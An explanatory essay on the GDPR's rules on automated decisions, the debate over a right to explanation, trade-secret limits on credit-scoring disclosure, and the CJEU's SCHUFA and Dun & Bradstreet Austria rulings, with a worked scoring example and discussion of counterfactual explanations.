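# The GDPR right to explanation and trade secrets in automated decisions

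## The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the law of trade secrets

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her creditworthiness too low. She asked why, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

She relied on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. The GDPR governs what organisations may do with personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. That person is the "data subject", and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller". A few of the GDPR's provisions concern automated decisions about people, and scholars have argued since 2016 over whether those provisions contain a right to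 have such a decision explained. Credit agencies have responded to people who ask about their scores by invoking trade secret law. Both arguments depend heavily on wording, some of which is vague and some of which is in a part of the GDPR that isn't legally binding.

### Article 22 and the duty to inform

Under Article 22(1), a data subject has the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Such a decision is usually called an automated decision. The legislature's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

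In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency, the CJEU treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, although the word "right" in its text suggests that somebody has to invoke it. A controller that makes an automated decision without a permitted ground therefore breaks the law even if nobody complains.

Article 22(2) permits an automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the data subject to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If EU or national law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that they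 must include at least those same rights. Article 22 does not contain the word "explanation".

The GDPR's rules on information come closer to a right to explanation. Three provisions require the controller to give the data subject "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The provisions differ in when this duty arises.

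- Article 13(2)(f) covers data that the controller collects from the data subject, for instance through an application form. The information is due at the moment of collection.
- Article 14(2)(g) covers data from elsewhere, which is the normal situation of a credit agency. The information is due within a reasonable period and at most one month, or sooner if the controller contacts the person or passes the data on before then.
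- Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access. The data subject can ask at any time, and the controller has one month to respond, with two further months available if requests are complex or numerous.

A notice given when data is collected comes before any decision, so it can describe how a system works but cannot give the reasons for a particular result. An answer to an access request may come after the decision, and can then address the result. The GDPR does not define "meaningful" or "logic", but Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. A controller that rejects a request must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

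All three provisions require this information "at least" where there is an automated decision as defined in Article 22, so a company that can plausibly deny having made such a decision can also deny having to explain the logic involved. SCHUFA used this argument in its defence.

These provisions remain in force, though the EU is working on a reform of the GDPR. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and only then can negotiations on a final text begin. The European Commission had proposed changing the structure of Article 22, but an early Council draft appears to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

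### What a recital can and cannot do

Article 22 does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble does. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which the legislature gives its reasons. The articles that follow contain the actual rules. Recital 71 covers the same subject as Article 22 and lists similar safeguards, but adds two more. The controller should give the person specific information, and the person should be able to get "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

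A recital cannot create an obligation by itself. In *Case C-162/97*, the CJEU held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the law's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear articles, as the CJEU did in the SCHUFA case when it cited Recital 71 to support a broad reading of "decision".

The legal status of the explanation in Recital 71 is therefore unclear. One can argue that the legislature considered a right to explanation and chose to leave it out of the binding text, or that Recital 71 is the natural place to look for the meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved", a vague phrase in the binding Article 15. The rule in *Case C-162/97* allows both readings, since a court that uses the recital to interpret Article 15 is not departing from any article.

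### Trade secrets in a scoring system

The EU's law on trade secrets dates from the same year as the GDPR. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) requires member states to protect trade secrets in their national law. Until then protection had been markedly uneven from one country to the next, and the directive brought the first common definition, as Dubey (2026) explains in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*. Information is a trade secret if it meets all of these conditions:

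1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get hold of it, either as a whole or "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components".
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The definition covers commercial information as well as technology. The directive's recitals mention information on customers and suppliers, business plans and market research. The protection is narrower than a patent's. It covers unlawful acquisition, use and disclosure, but independent discovery remains lawful, as EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, explains. No office examines a trade secret before the owner can claim one, so a company's statement that its method is secret is unverified until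 a court or authority has looked into it.

Suppose a credit scoring agency calculates a score from age, address and payment history. It divides ages into bands and assigns a value to each band, does something similar for the other factors, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone in the business knows that payment history bears on creditworthiness, so that fact alone would fail the definition's first condition. The exact weights, the formula and the boundaries of the bands may meet it. A particular combination of familiar factors may also meet it, because the words "configuration and assembly" cover combinations. The software code that carries out the calculation can qualify as a trade secret too.

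The comparison groups may be the most valuable part. As the CJEU described it, SCHUFA's scoring rests on the assumption that one can predict a person's behaviour by assigning them to a group of people with comparable characteristics whose past behaviour is known. A competitor that learned how an agency draws up its groups, and how often the members of each group repaid their debts, could save itself much work. For all these parts, the second condition looks fairly easy to meet. The third depends on the agency's conduct, since an agency that had published its weights in a sales brochure could hardly claim them as a secret. The data subject's own date of birth or address seems much harder to treat as the agency's trade secret, even if the agency uses them as inputs.

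A scoring method can therefore be both a trade secret and the "logic involved" in an automated decision. The GDPR addresses this kind of conflict in two passages that do not quite match. Under Article 15(4), which is binding, the right to obtain a copy of one's data "shall not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". This provision does not mention trade secrets, and on its wording it limits only the right to a copy in Article 15(3), not the right to information about the logic in Article 15(1)(h). Recital 63 is broader and covers the right of access as a whole, which should not adversely affect the rights of others, "including trade secrets or intellectual property" and in particular software copyright. It adds that the result "should not be a refusal to provide all information to the data subject".

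According to Recital 35 of the trade secrets directive, the directive should not affect data protection rights, in particular the right of access. Each law thus has a recital that accommodates the interest the other protects, but neither has an article on which interest prevails. Article 23 of the GDPR allows national legislatures to restrict the right of access to protect the rights of others. Any such restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate.

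Article 9 of the directive offers a practical model for handling secrets in court. Judges in trade secret litigation can restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group of people and publish a judgment with the confidential passages removed. The group must include at least one individual from each side, along with the lawyers. This suits a dispute between two companies over a stolen formula better than a dispute with a consumer in which the company's whole objection is to her seeing the formula.

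### The SCHUFA ruling of 2023

Both the SCHUFA case and the Austrian phone contract case came to the CJEU as requests for a preliminary ruling. A national court that needs to know what a provision of EU law means can pause its proceedings and send questions to the CJEU. The parties, the European Commission and the governments of member states may submit their views, and an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the court, often gives an opinion before the judges rule. The CJEU interprets the law, and the case then returns to the national court to be decided. That court must apply the CJEU's answer, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, as the CJEU explained in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The CJEU also relies on the national court for the facts, which turned out to be important in SCHUFA.

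SCHUFA is a private company that supplies banks and other businesses with information on consumers' creditworthiness. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused on grounds of trade secrecy to disclose which elements went into the calculation and how it weighted them. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

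OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which saw that SCHUFA's last argument could leave her unable to get information about the scoring from either SCHUFA or the bank. If the bank's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA had made no automated decision and owed OQ no information about the logic of one. The bank might owe her that information, but it could not provide it, because it had received a finished score and did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. In October 2021 the court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the decision.

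The CJEU answered yes on 7 December 2023, in its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The judges divided Article 22(1) into three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, a term they found broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing. They readily found that it did, since the Wiesbaden court had asked about a score that a machine had calculated. Third, the decision had to affect the person significantly. On this point they relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is insufficient.

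Under the CJEU's ruling, a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The CJEU justified this partly by the gap that the Wiesbaden court had found. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies might circumvent the rules, and the data subject could not get the information from either company.

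Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Before the ruling, a bank could argue that its decision was not solely automated because an employee had looked at the application. That argument does not help the agency under the new test. If the employee turns down nearly everyone with a low score, the bank is still drawing strongly on the score. The judges set no threshold for "strongly", however, and elsewhere in the judgment they wrote of a score that plays "a determining role". Whether an agency owes an explanation now depends on how much its clients rely on its scores, which an outsider will often find difficult to prove.

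The prohibition in Article 22(1) now applied to SCHUFA, so it needed one of the permitted grounds to continue scoring. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible ground, a provision on scoring in the German data protection act, but had serious doubts about it because the provision regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The CJEU did not rule on SCHUFA's other defence, trade secrecy. Its judgment made clear that a credit agency could be required to provide meaningful information about its logic, but left uncertain how much the agency had to reveal and whether secrecy could excuse it. The CJEU had paused the Austrian phone contract case until it decided SCHUFA's, and then asked the court in Vienna whether it still needed a ruling. In January 2024 the Vienna court replied that it did, because the SCHUFA judgment had not answered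 its questions.

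## The dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

The best-known early claim that the GDPR contains a right to explanation came in June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the law. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

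Goodman and Flaxman's paper contains very little legal argument. Its longest part concerns discrimination, and the section on explanation spends about a paragraph on the law. They cite the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 and 14, then discuss the technical side of explaining an algorithm. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that one could tell which factors mattered most or whether belonging to a minority made an applicant less likely to get a loan. They expected this to be easy with a simple linear model and very hard with a neural network. Their only remark on secrecy is a footnote saying it was unclear whether companies would have to disclose their algorithms or training data.

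The legal basis also changed between versions of the paper. Selbst and Powles (2017) report in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that the first version relied on Recital 71, and that a later one replaced it with Articles 13 and 14, presumably because recitals are not binding. Goodman and Flaxman still did not discuss the identical phrase in Article 15, which became the most important provision in the dispute.

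### Two distinctions

The main reply, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017), appeared online in January 2017. It begins by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A system explanation describes how a decision system works in general. For example, a credit agency might describe the types of data it considers, the purpose of the score and how a low score can affect interest rates. A decision explanation gives the reasons the system reached a particular result about a particular person, including the data that counted in her case and the weight of each item.

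They also distinguished explanations by timing, since a controller can normally explain a decision only after making it. They made an exception for simple models that a company fully discloses, because people can then work out in advance what decision they will get.

Wachter and colleagues wrote that in public debate, a "right to explanation" meant a right to an explanation of a decision after it was made. They looked for a binding right of that kind in three places in the GDPR and concluded that none contained it.

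### Article 22(3) and Recital 71

Recital 71 lists an explanation among the safeguards, but Article 22(3) does not. Wachter and colleagues argued that the recital could not fill this gap, because courts use recitals to resolve ambiguities and Article 22(3)'s list of minimum requirements seemed to them unambiguous. They also argued from the rule of law that, given the heavy fines regulators can impose under the GDPR, it would be unfair to penalize a company for breaching a duty the legislature had never clearly stated.

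Selbst and Powles agreed that Article 22 does not create the right by itself, but pointed out that its list of safeguards is not exhaustive. The binding text requires "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights and interests, and names three that a controller must provide "at least", so it does not exclude a fourth. In their view, Article 22 and Recital 71 support a right that comes from Articles 13 to 15.

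Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, also counted a right to explanation among the GDPR's rules on algorithmic accountability, and complained that the dispute over it had obscured the others.

Wachter and colleagues conceded that the right to contest a decision may be meaningless to someone who cannot understand how the company reached it, and that a court might one day read a right to explanation into Article 22(3) for that reason. But they also noted that the right to contest had been more limited in British law, where the Data Protection Act 1998 let people demand a new decision without giving them any means of assessing the old one.

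Their other evidence came from the drafting history. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. In November 2013 a European Parliament report proposed adding one to the binding article, as part of a right to human assessment. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, mentioned the explanation only in a recital in its December 2014 draft, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislature had deliberately made the explanation non-binding.

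Selbst and Powles called this history inconclusive. Negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and their failure to agree on an addition does not show that they all opposed its substance. They may also have thought that other articles already covered it. Brkan's *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* provides some support for that possibility. The Commission's original article on profiling had a paragraph on telling people about automated processing and its envisaged effects, and this duty ended up in Articles 13 and 14.

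The Parliament's proposed text referred to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", meaning the human assessment. Selbst and Powles read it that way, whereas Goodman and Flaxman had inserted the word "algorithmic" when they quoted the similar words of Recital 71. If Selbst and Powles are right, the Parliament's text would have made a company explain what its employee concluded on review, so its rejection is rather weak evidence about a duty to explain what the machine did.

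### Notices under Articles 13 and 14

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14 could not require an explanation of a decision. First, the notice normally comes before the decision. Second, those articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, but the safeguards are in paragraph 3. They therefore argued that the explanation Recital 71 lists as a safeguard is not part of the notice.

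The second reason does not affect Selbst and Powles's argument, which relies on the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" and needs no link to the safeguards. They answered the first with a technical argument. Machine-learning models are generally deterministic once built, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Wachter and colleagues had listed the weighting of factors and "case-specific decision rules" as parts of a decision explanation. Selbst and Powles replied that a model applies the same rules and weights to every case. Anyone who has a complete account of the model and the person's data can therefore work out the result, even before the company announces it.

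This argument holds if the account of the system is complete. If a credit agency published its age bands, values and weights, an applicant could calculate her own score and would need no separate decision explanation. If the agency told her only that it considers age, address and payment history, she would have a system explanation but still not know why her score was low. Neither side believed that the GDPR requires a complete account, and Selbst and Powles accepted that trade secrecy could prevent one. Their technical point therefore does not settle how much a partial account must contain.

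They based their argument about partial explanations on the word "meaningful". They thought a bare list of factors might help someone spot an error in her data but would explain little. An account of how much each factor matters on average might be informative for a typical applicant but useless to an unusual one. They concluded that, because the right belongs to each individual, information is not meaningful to her if it leaves her unable to understand her own case.

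### The right of access in Article 15

Wachter and colleagues found Article 15 harder to dismiss because timing does not rule out a decision explanation under it. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter, but they found several signs in it that pointed towards a system explanation.

- Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, where in their view the words could refer only to the system.
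- "Envisaged consequences" looks to the future, and the German version of the GDPR speaks of intended effects. Both would be odd in an account of a past decision.
- Recital 71 uses the plainer phrase "an explanation of the decision reached". A legislature that wanted the same thing in Article 15 could have repeated it.

Selbst and Powles objected that the narrow reading of Articles 13 and 14 depended on timing, so it made little sense to extend it to Article 15, where the timing problem does not arise. They also stressed a change of wording that Wachter and colleagues had passed over. The GDPR requires "meaningful information" about the logic involved, whereas the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which it replaced, gave people "knowledge of the logic involved".

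Selbst and Powles proposed to judge whether information is meaningful from the position of the data subject, who presumably has no technical training, and by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, it should enable her to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. Someone refused a loan should understand the refusal well enough to contest it, or to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. Selbst and Powles did not want to prescribe a form. A rule that every explanation must list the main factors, for instance, might keep companies from using a complex model that they could usefully explain in another way. The French and Dutch versions of the GDPR refer to "useful" information, which suits this approach.

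In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, Malgieri and Comandé also found a right in the GDPR, but called it a right to "legibility". They worried that many algorithms are unknown and unintelligible to the people they affect, and that some machine-learning systems may be unintelligible even to the controller. Disclosure alone would not help much with such a system.

Draft guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, issued in October 2017, partly supported each side. As Selbst and Powles reported, it said that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis the controller made it. But it also said that Article 15 "implies a more general form of oversight", rather than a right to have a particular decision explained. Selbst and Powles acknowledged the second passage but replied that the two kinds of explanation are hard to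 separate.

Selbst and Powles seem to have the stronger argument on the text alone. Their reading gives the word "meaningful" an effect, and it explains why a right that people can use after a decision should help them deal with that decision. The future-oriented wording is a difficulty for their reading, though "envisaged consequences" may be a separate item on the list of things the controller must tell people.

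### National law before the GDPR

Wachter and colleagues placed more weight on how national law had treated the old directive's right of access. French law entitled people to the general logic and the types of data, but not fully to the weights. The UK's act expressly exempted trade secrets. A German statute entitled people to the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision, and a separate provision covered the "logical structure" of the processing. Wachter and colleagues argued that the German legislature would not have needed both provisions if "logic" had already included reasons.

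Austrian practice was less consistent. In 2007 the country's data protection commission suggested that the right to know the logic could extend to the criteria and their weights, subject to a case-by-case check for trade secrets. The remark was hypothetical, because the applicant had invoked a different right.

The most important precedent was the judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice of 28 January 2014 on SCHUFA's credit scores (VI ZR 156/13). According to Wachter and colleagues, the court held that a person may learn which data went into her score, so that she can correct mistakes or contest the result. The court allowed SCHUFA to keep the score formula secret, including the weights, the statistical values and the comparison groups.

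The court did not, however, decide how far a company's duty to disclose the logic of an automated decision goes, because it found that SCHUFA had only prepared evidence and a human had made the actual decision. Wachter and colleagues reported this limit, and used the judgment as a sign that courts strongly tend to protect trade secrets.

Selbst and Powles thought that the German and Austrian material proved little about the GDPR because it consisted of non-binding interpretations, from two countries, of seldom-used provisions in a law that the EU had since repealed. They also found Wachter and colleagues inconsistent for rejecting Recital 71 on the ground that recitals are not binding, while relying on recitals, chiefly Recital 63, to argue that trade secrets would severely limit any explanation.

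The German judgment looks even weaker since the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which undercut the idea that a score merely prepares a human decision. But the judgment's distinction between inputs and method could remain valid, because a court can accept that people have a right to an explanation and still hold that the explanation need not include the weights.

### A limited "right to be informed"

Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR grants a "right to be informed", under which people can learn that a company makes automated decisions about them and how its system works in general, subject to limits that protect trade secrets and other interests. Selbst and Powles found this label irresponsible. They argued that a right to an explanation of the system is a right to an explanation, and they expected that the first company sued over the provision would cite Wachter and colleagues' paper,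 whose title denied that any such right existed. The criticism of the title is fair, but it does not settle whether people can demand reasons for a particular decision.

Wachter and colleagues did not welcome the gap they had found. They made eight recommendations, several of which would have strengthened the data subject's position:

- The legislature should put a right to explanation into Article 22(3) if it wanted one, and specify what evidence a controller must supply. The weights and the general logic might be enough.
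- It should state whether Article 15 requires a system explanation or a decision explanation.
- It should stop companies from avoiding Article 22 through token human involvement, perhaps by covering decisions "predominantly" based on automated processing, as the Parliament had proposed.
- A trusted third party should be able to examine scoring systems and individual decisions, so that someone could check them without exposing trade secrets to the public.

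They also wrote that, without new legislation, it was "plausible (but unlikely)" that a court would derive a right to a decision explanation from Article 15. The CJEU confirmed a right to explanation in February 2025, as the law firm Stibbe reports in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*.

### Whether an explanation is a good remedy

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different objection, which applies even if the right exists. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they feared that the search for a right to explanation was "at best distracting" and could at worst encourage a "transparency fallacy", which they described in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) as an illusion of remedy. They still considered meaningful information about algorithms more feasible than people commonly thought.

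The Austrian phone case illustrates this worry. If the woman learned that her address had lowered her score, she would still have no contract. She would have to decide whether the reason was unlawful, then find the time and money to fight it. An explanation also doesn't help people who never ask for one, even if the same scoring rule harms them.

The right may not apply to many decisions. Edwards, in *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?*, a set of lecture slides, asks how many decisions are "solely" automated and whether a targeted advertisement has a significant enough effect to count. Brkan compares Article 22, with all its exceptions, to a Swiss cheese with giant holes. Edwards, however, reads Article 15 more broadly than most, as a source of information about automated processing even where Article 22 does not apply.

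Edwards and Veale looked to other parts of the GDPR, including the right to have data erased, the right to move data to another provider, and the duty to assess risks before starting certain kinds of processing. Some of these tools place the work on the company or a regulator instead of the individual. For people who do want an explanation, Edwards and Veale preferred one centred on the person's own case. *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, summarises their reasons for not simply handing over source code, which may tell people too little, reveal other people's data and help users game the system. Edwards and Veale suggested examining a system's inputs and outputs.

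*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) takes a similar approach, although it starts from the view that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation. A counterfactual statement describes how a result would have differed if some of the person's data had been different. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed the check with one fewer unpaid bill. The applicant can act on this information or dispute it, while the agency keeps its formula secret. However, the statement does not show whether the formula treats people like her fairly, so it cannot replace an audit.

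### The Dutch cases against Uber and Ola

Dutch courts had to apply these provisions before the CJEU settled the matter. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam for access to their data and information about automated decisions. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court required Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision. Mostowy (2022) notes that the court based this requirement on Article 15 in view of Article 22. Selbst and Powles had favoured the same legal basis.

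The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers in April 2023. It treated Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts as automated decisions, because the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. The court also rejected both companies' argument that trade secrecy entitled them to withhold information about their systems. It considered a refusal disproportionate, given the decisions' effect on the drivers.

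When the German court protected SCHUFA's formula in 2014, it saw no automated decision in the case. The Amsterdam court applied the GDPR to decisions it considered automated, so its rulings are a better guide to Article 15. However, they did not bind courts in other member states, and the Austrian phone contract case was already before the CJEU.

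## What the Court of Justice decided in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The woman in the Austrian phone case, called CK in the court papers, won her case against the credit agency in October 2019. When the CJEU gave its judgment on 27 February 2025, nobody had yet made the agency comply.

### The ruling that Vienna did not enforce

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in its assessment. The agency, then called Bisnode Austria and now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to disclose nothing more. It had told CK only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the CJEU, the Federal Administrative Court held on 23 October 2019 that this information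 did not let her understand how the score was produced, and that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h).

The agency had two weeks to supply the information or give adequate reasons for withholding it, but it sent CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application in January 2020 because it thought the agency had told her enough.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which took the view that the city had overstepped its powers, because an enforcing authority has to carry out a final ruling and may not reconsider it. The court now had to write the enforcement order itself. Austrian law required the order to leave no doubt about what the agency had to do, and "meaningful information about the logic involved" was not precise enough. The court therefore appointed a university professor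 as an expert.

The expert said the agency should disclose the data about CK that it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said it should also list at least 100 other people's scores from around the same time, and document at least 25 of them in full, so that CK could check this information.

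The Vienna court had reason to want such checks, because it thought it highly probable that the agency's account was false. The agency said its automated rating had shown CK to be particularly creditworthy, yet the operator had concluded from the rating it received that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

In February 2022 it sent the CJEU six questions, some with long sub-questions. In substance, it wanted to know:

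- what information counts as "meaningful", and whether it must include the input data, their influence on the rating and the reasons for the rating;
- whether the information must be good enough for the person to contest the decision under Article 22(3), and to check that the agency's account is true;
- whether an agency can show trade secrets and other people's data to a court or authority only, and what the person must receive in that case;
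- whether Austria could keep section 4(6) of its Data Protection Act, under which the right of access does not, as a rule, exist where it would endanger a trade secret.

### How the judges reached a right to an explanation

Advocate General Richard de la Tour delivered his opinion to the CJEU in September 2024. He cited Goodman and Flaxman, Wachter and colleagues, and Selbst and Powles among the scholars who had contributed to the debate. His approach was close to that of Selbst and Powles, arguing that a person can use her rights only if someone explains the technical process in a way she can understand.

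The judges largely agreed. They started with the wording and compared the different language versions. In paragraph 40 they noted that the Dutch and Portuguese texts have words for "useful", the Romanian has a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish have words that stress importance. They treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text has a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles". The judges combined the two in paragraph 43, where they held that Article 15(1)(h) covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a machine uses personal data to obtain a specific result.

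That definition could still describe a mere system explanation, but the Court went further by considering the purpose of the information. In paragraph 55, it held that the main purpose is to let a person use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her view of an automated decision and contest it. Those rights would not fully protect her, the Court reasoned in paragraph 56, if she could not first understand the reasons for the decision. In paragraph 57, it cited the right to an explanation in Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form.

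The same purpose limits what the controller can give as an explanation. Under paragraph 59, neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the decision-making is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Under paragraph 61, the controller must explain its system even if the system's complexity makes that difficult.

The word "actually" matters in CK's case because, if the agency had produced one result for her and another for the operator, she could demand the profile that the operator received, and paragraph 65 requires the agency to explain how it arrived at that one. The judges did not adopt all of the Advocate General's proposals on accuracy. They left out his requirements that the information include the criteria and their weighting and that it be complete enough for the person to verify a causal link between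 the method and the result. CK is entitled to a true explanation, but the judges did not say how she could check whether she had received one.

### What remains of the sceptics' case

The Court rejected the central claim of Wachter and colleagues, that Article 15 promises only an explanation of how the system works in general. It also rejected a claim in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, that the GDPR does not link the right to information with the right to contest a decision. The paper argued this because Articles 13 to 15 do not refer to Article 22(3), and added that an earlier draft would have referred to the whole article.

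The judges did not answer this argument. They also relied on the data protection authorities' guidelines to support the point that a controller need not disclose a full algorithm, but did not mention the passage that favours the sceptics. The sceptics' reading of the text was respectable, but the judges did not adopt it because they gave more weight to the right's purpose.

Several of the sceptics' other premises still hold. Recital 71 creates no right by itself, since the Court found the right in Article 15 and used the recital to interpret it. The right still applies only where there is an automated decision, although the SCHUFA ruling of 2023 had already broadened that term. Nobody has to show the data subject the system's inner workings, and trade secrets can still limit what she learns.

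### A worked score

An invented scoring system shows what the ruling might require. Every applicant starts with 600 points, loses 80 for each payment default and 30 for each extra address, and gains 5 for each year of credit history. The cut-off is 540. An applicant with one default, two extra addresses and six years of history gets

600 − 80 − (2 × 30) + (6 × 5) = 490

and the agency's client refuses her. Without the default she would have had 570 points and a contract. The agency could tell her any of three things.

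| Disclosure | What the applicant learns | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| A list of data types: defaults, addresses, length of credit history | Which data counted, but not why she failed | Very little |
| The full formula and the cut-off | Everything, if she can do the sum | The whole method |
| A counterfactual statement: "You scored 490 and needed 540. Without the default you would have scored 570." | The default was enough to sink her application | A default costs 80 points |

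A list of the data used is probably insufficient. Paragraph 61, read alone, might seem to allow it, because it requires only that the person can understand which of her data the controller has used. But the press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". That fits the judges' reasoning better, since a person can't contest a refusal if she knows only which data were used.

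The formula is a less obvious case than paragraph 59 suggests, because the judges objected to complex formulas and this one fits on a single line. Many applicants could follow it, particularly with a sentence of explanation. The Advocate General saw nothing to stop a controller from volunteering technical details if it also explains them. The judges' objection would apply more clearly to a real scoring formula with dozens of factors.

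The judges singled out only one form of explanation for approval, the counterfactual statement, which tells a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. In paragraph 62 they wrote that the Vienna court could find such an explanation "sufficiently transparent and intelligible". They left that decision to the Vienna court and did not say that one such statement is always enough.

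In the example, a single statement leaves out a good deal. If the applicant had kept her default but never moved house, she would have scored 550 and passed. Ten more years of credit history would also have brought her to 540. All three statements are true, and an agency that has to give only one can choose the one least likely to cause it trouble. It might mention the default, which sounds like a fair reason, rather than the addresses, which sound like a poor one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell noted that the smallest change may not be the most helpful to mention, and recommended offering several diverse counterfactuals. The judges did not say how many counterfactuals an agency must give or how it should choose them.

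### Whether the explanation helps anyone contest a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better result next time. The CJEU's standard rests on the first two aims. Counterfactuals most obviously serve the third. They also fit the wording of Article 15 awkwardly, since their 2017 paper says that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved". A controller that offers only a counterfactual may therefore fall short of explaining its procedure and principles.

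*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) raises a more technical objection. It distinguishes recourse, where a person accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, from contestation, where she thinks the decision is wrong. It argues that counterfactuals, even combined with sound intuitions about fairness, show only that the system errs somewhere near her case.

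Suppose another applicant scores 535 and learns that one more year of history would have given her 540. She objects that two such similar people should get the same result. Even if she is right, that shows only that one of the two results is wrong, and the mistake might be the other person's acceptance. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about two other common techniques: LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum, and Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to determine the result.

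They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers could have built many models that perform about as well as the one they chose. If 60 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 40 would accept her, a model picked at random has at least roughly a 40 percent chance of getting her case wrong.
- **Wrong data.** She proves that an entry is false, and the same model accepts her once someone corrects it.
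- **Evidence the model never considered.** She might show, for example, that she moved twice because her employer sent her to new offices.

A counterfactual helps most with the second kind. If the default in the worked example belongs to a stranger with the same name, knowing that she would have scored 570 without it gives the applicant nearly all she needs to make her case. She also needs to know that the entry exists, which she can find out by using her right under Article 15 to access her data. The objection is therefore strongest when the data are correct and the applicant disputes the agency's judgement of her. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave discrimination aside. Someone who learns that her sex or her neighbourhood lowered her score may have a legal complaint even if the prediction is accurate.

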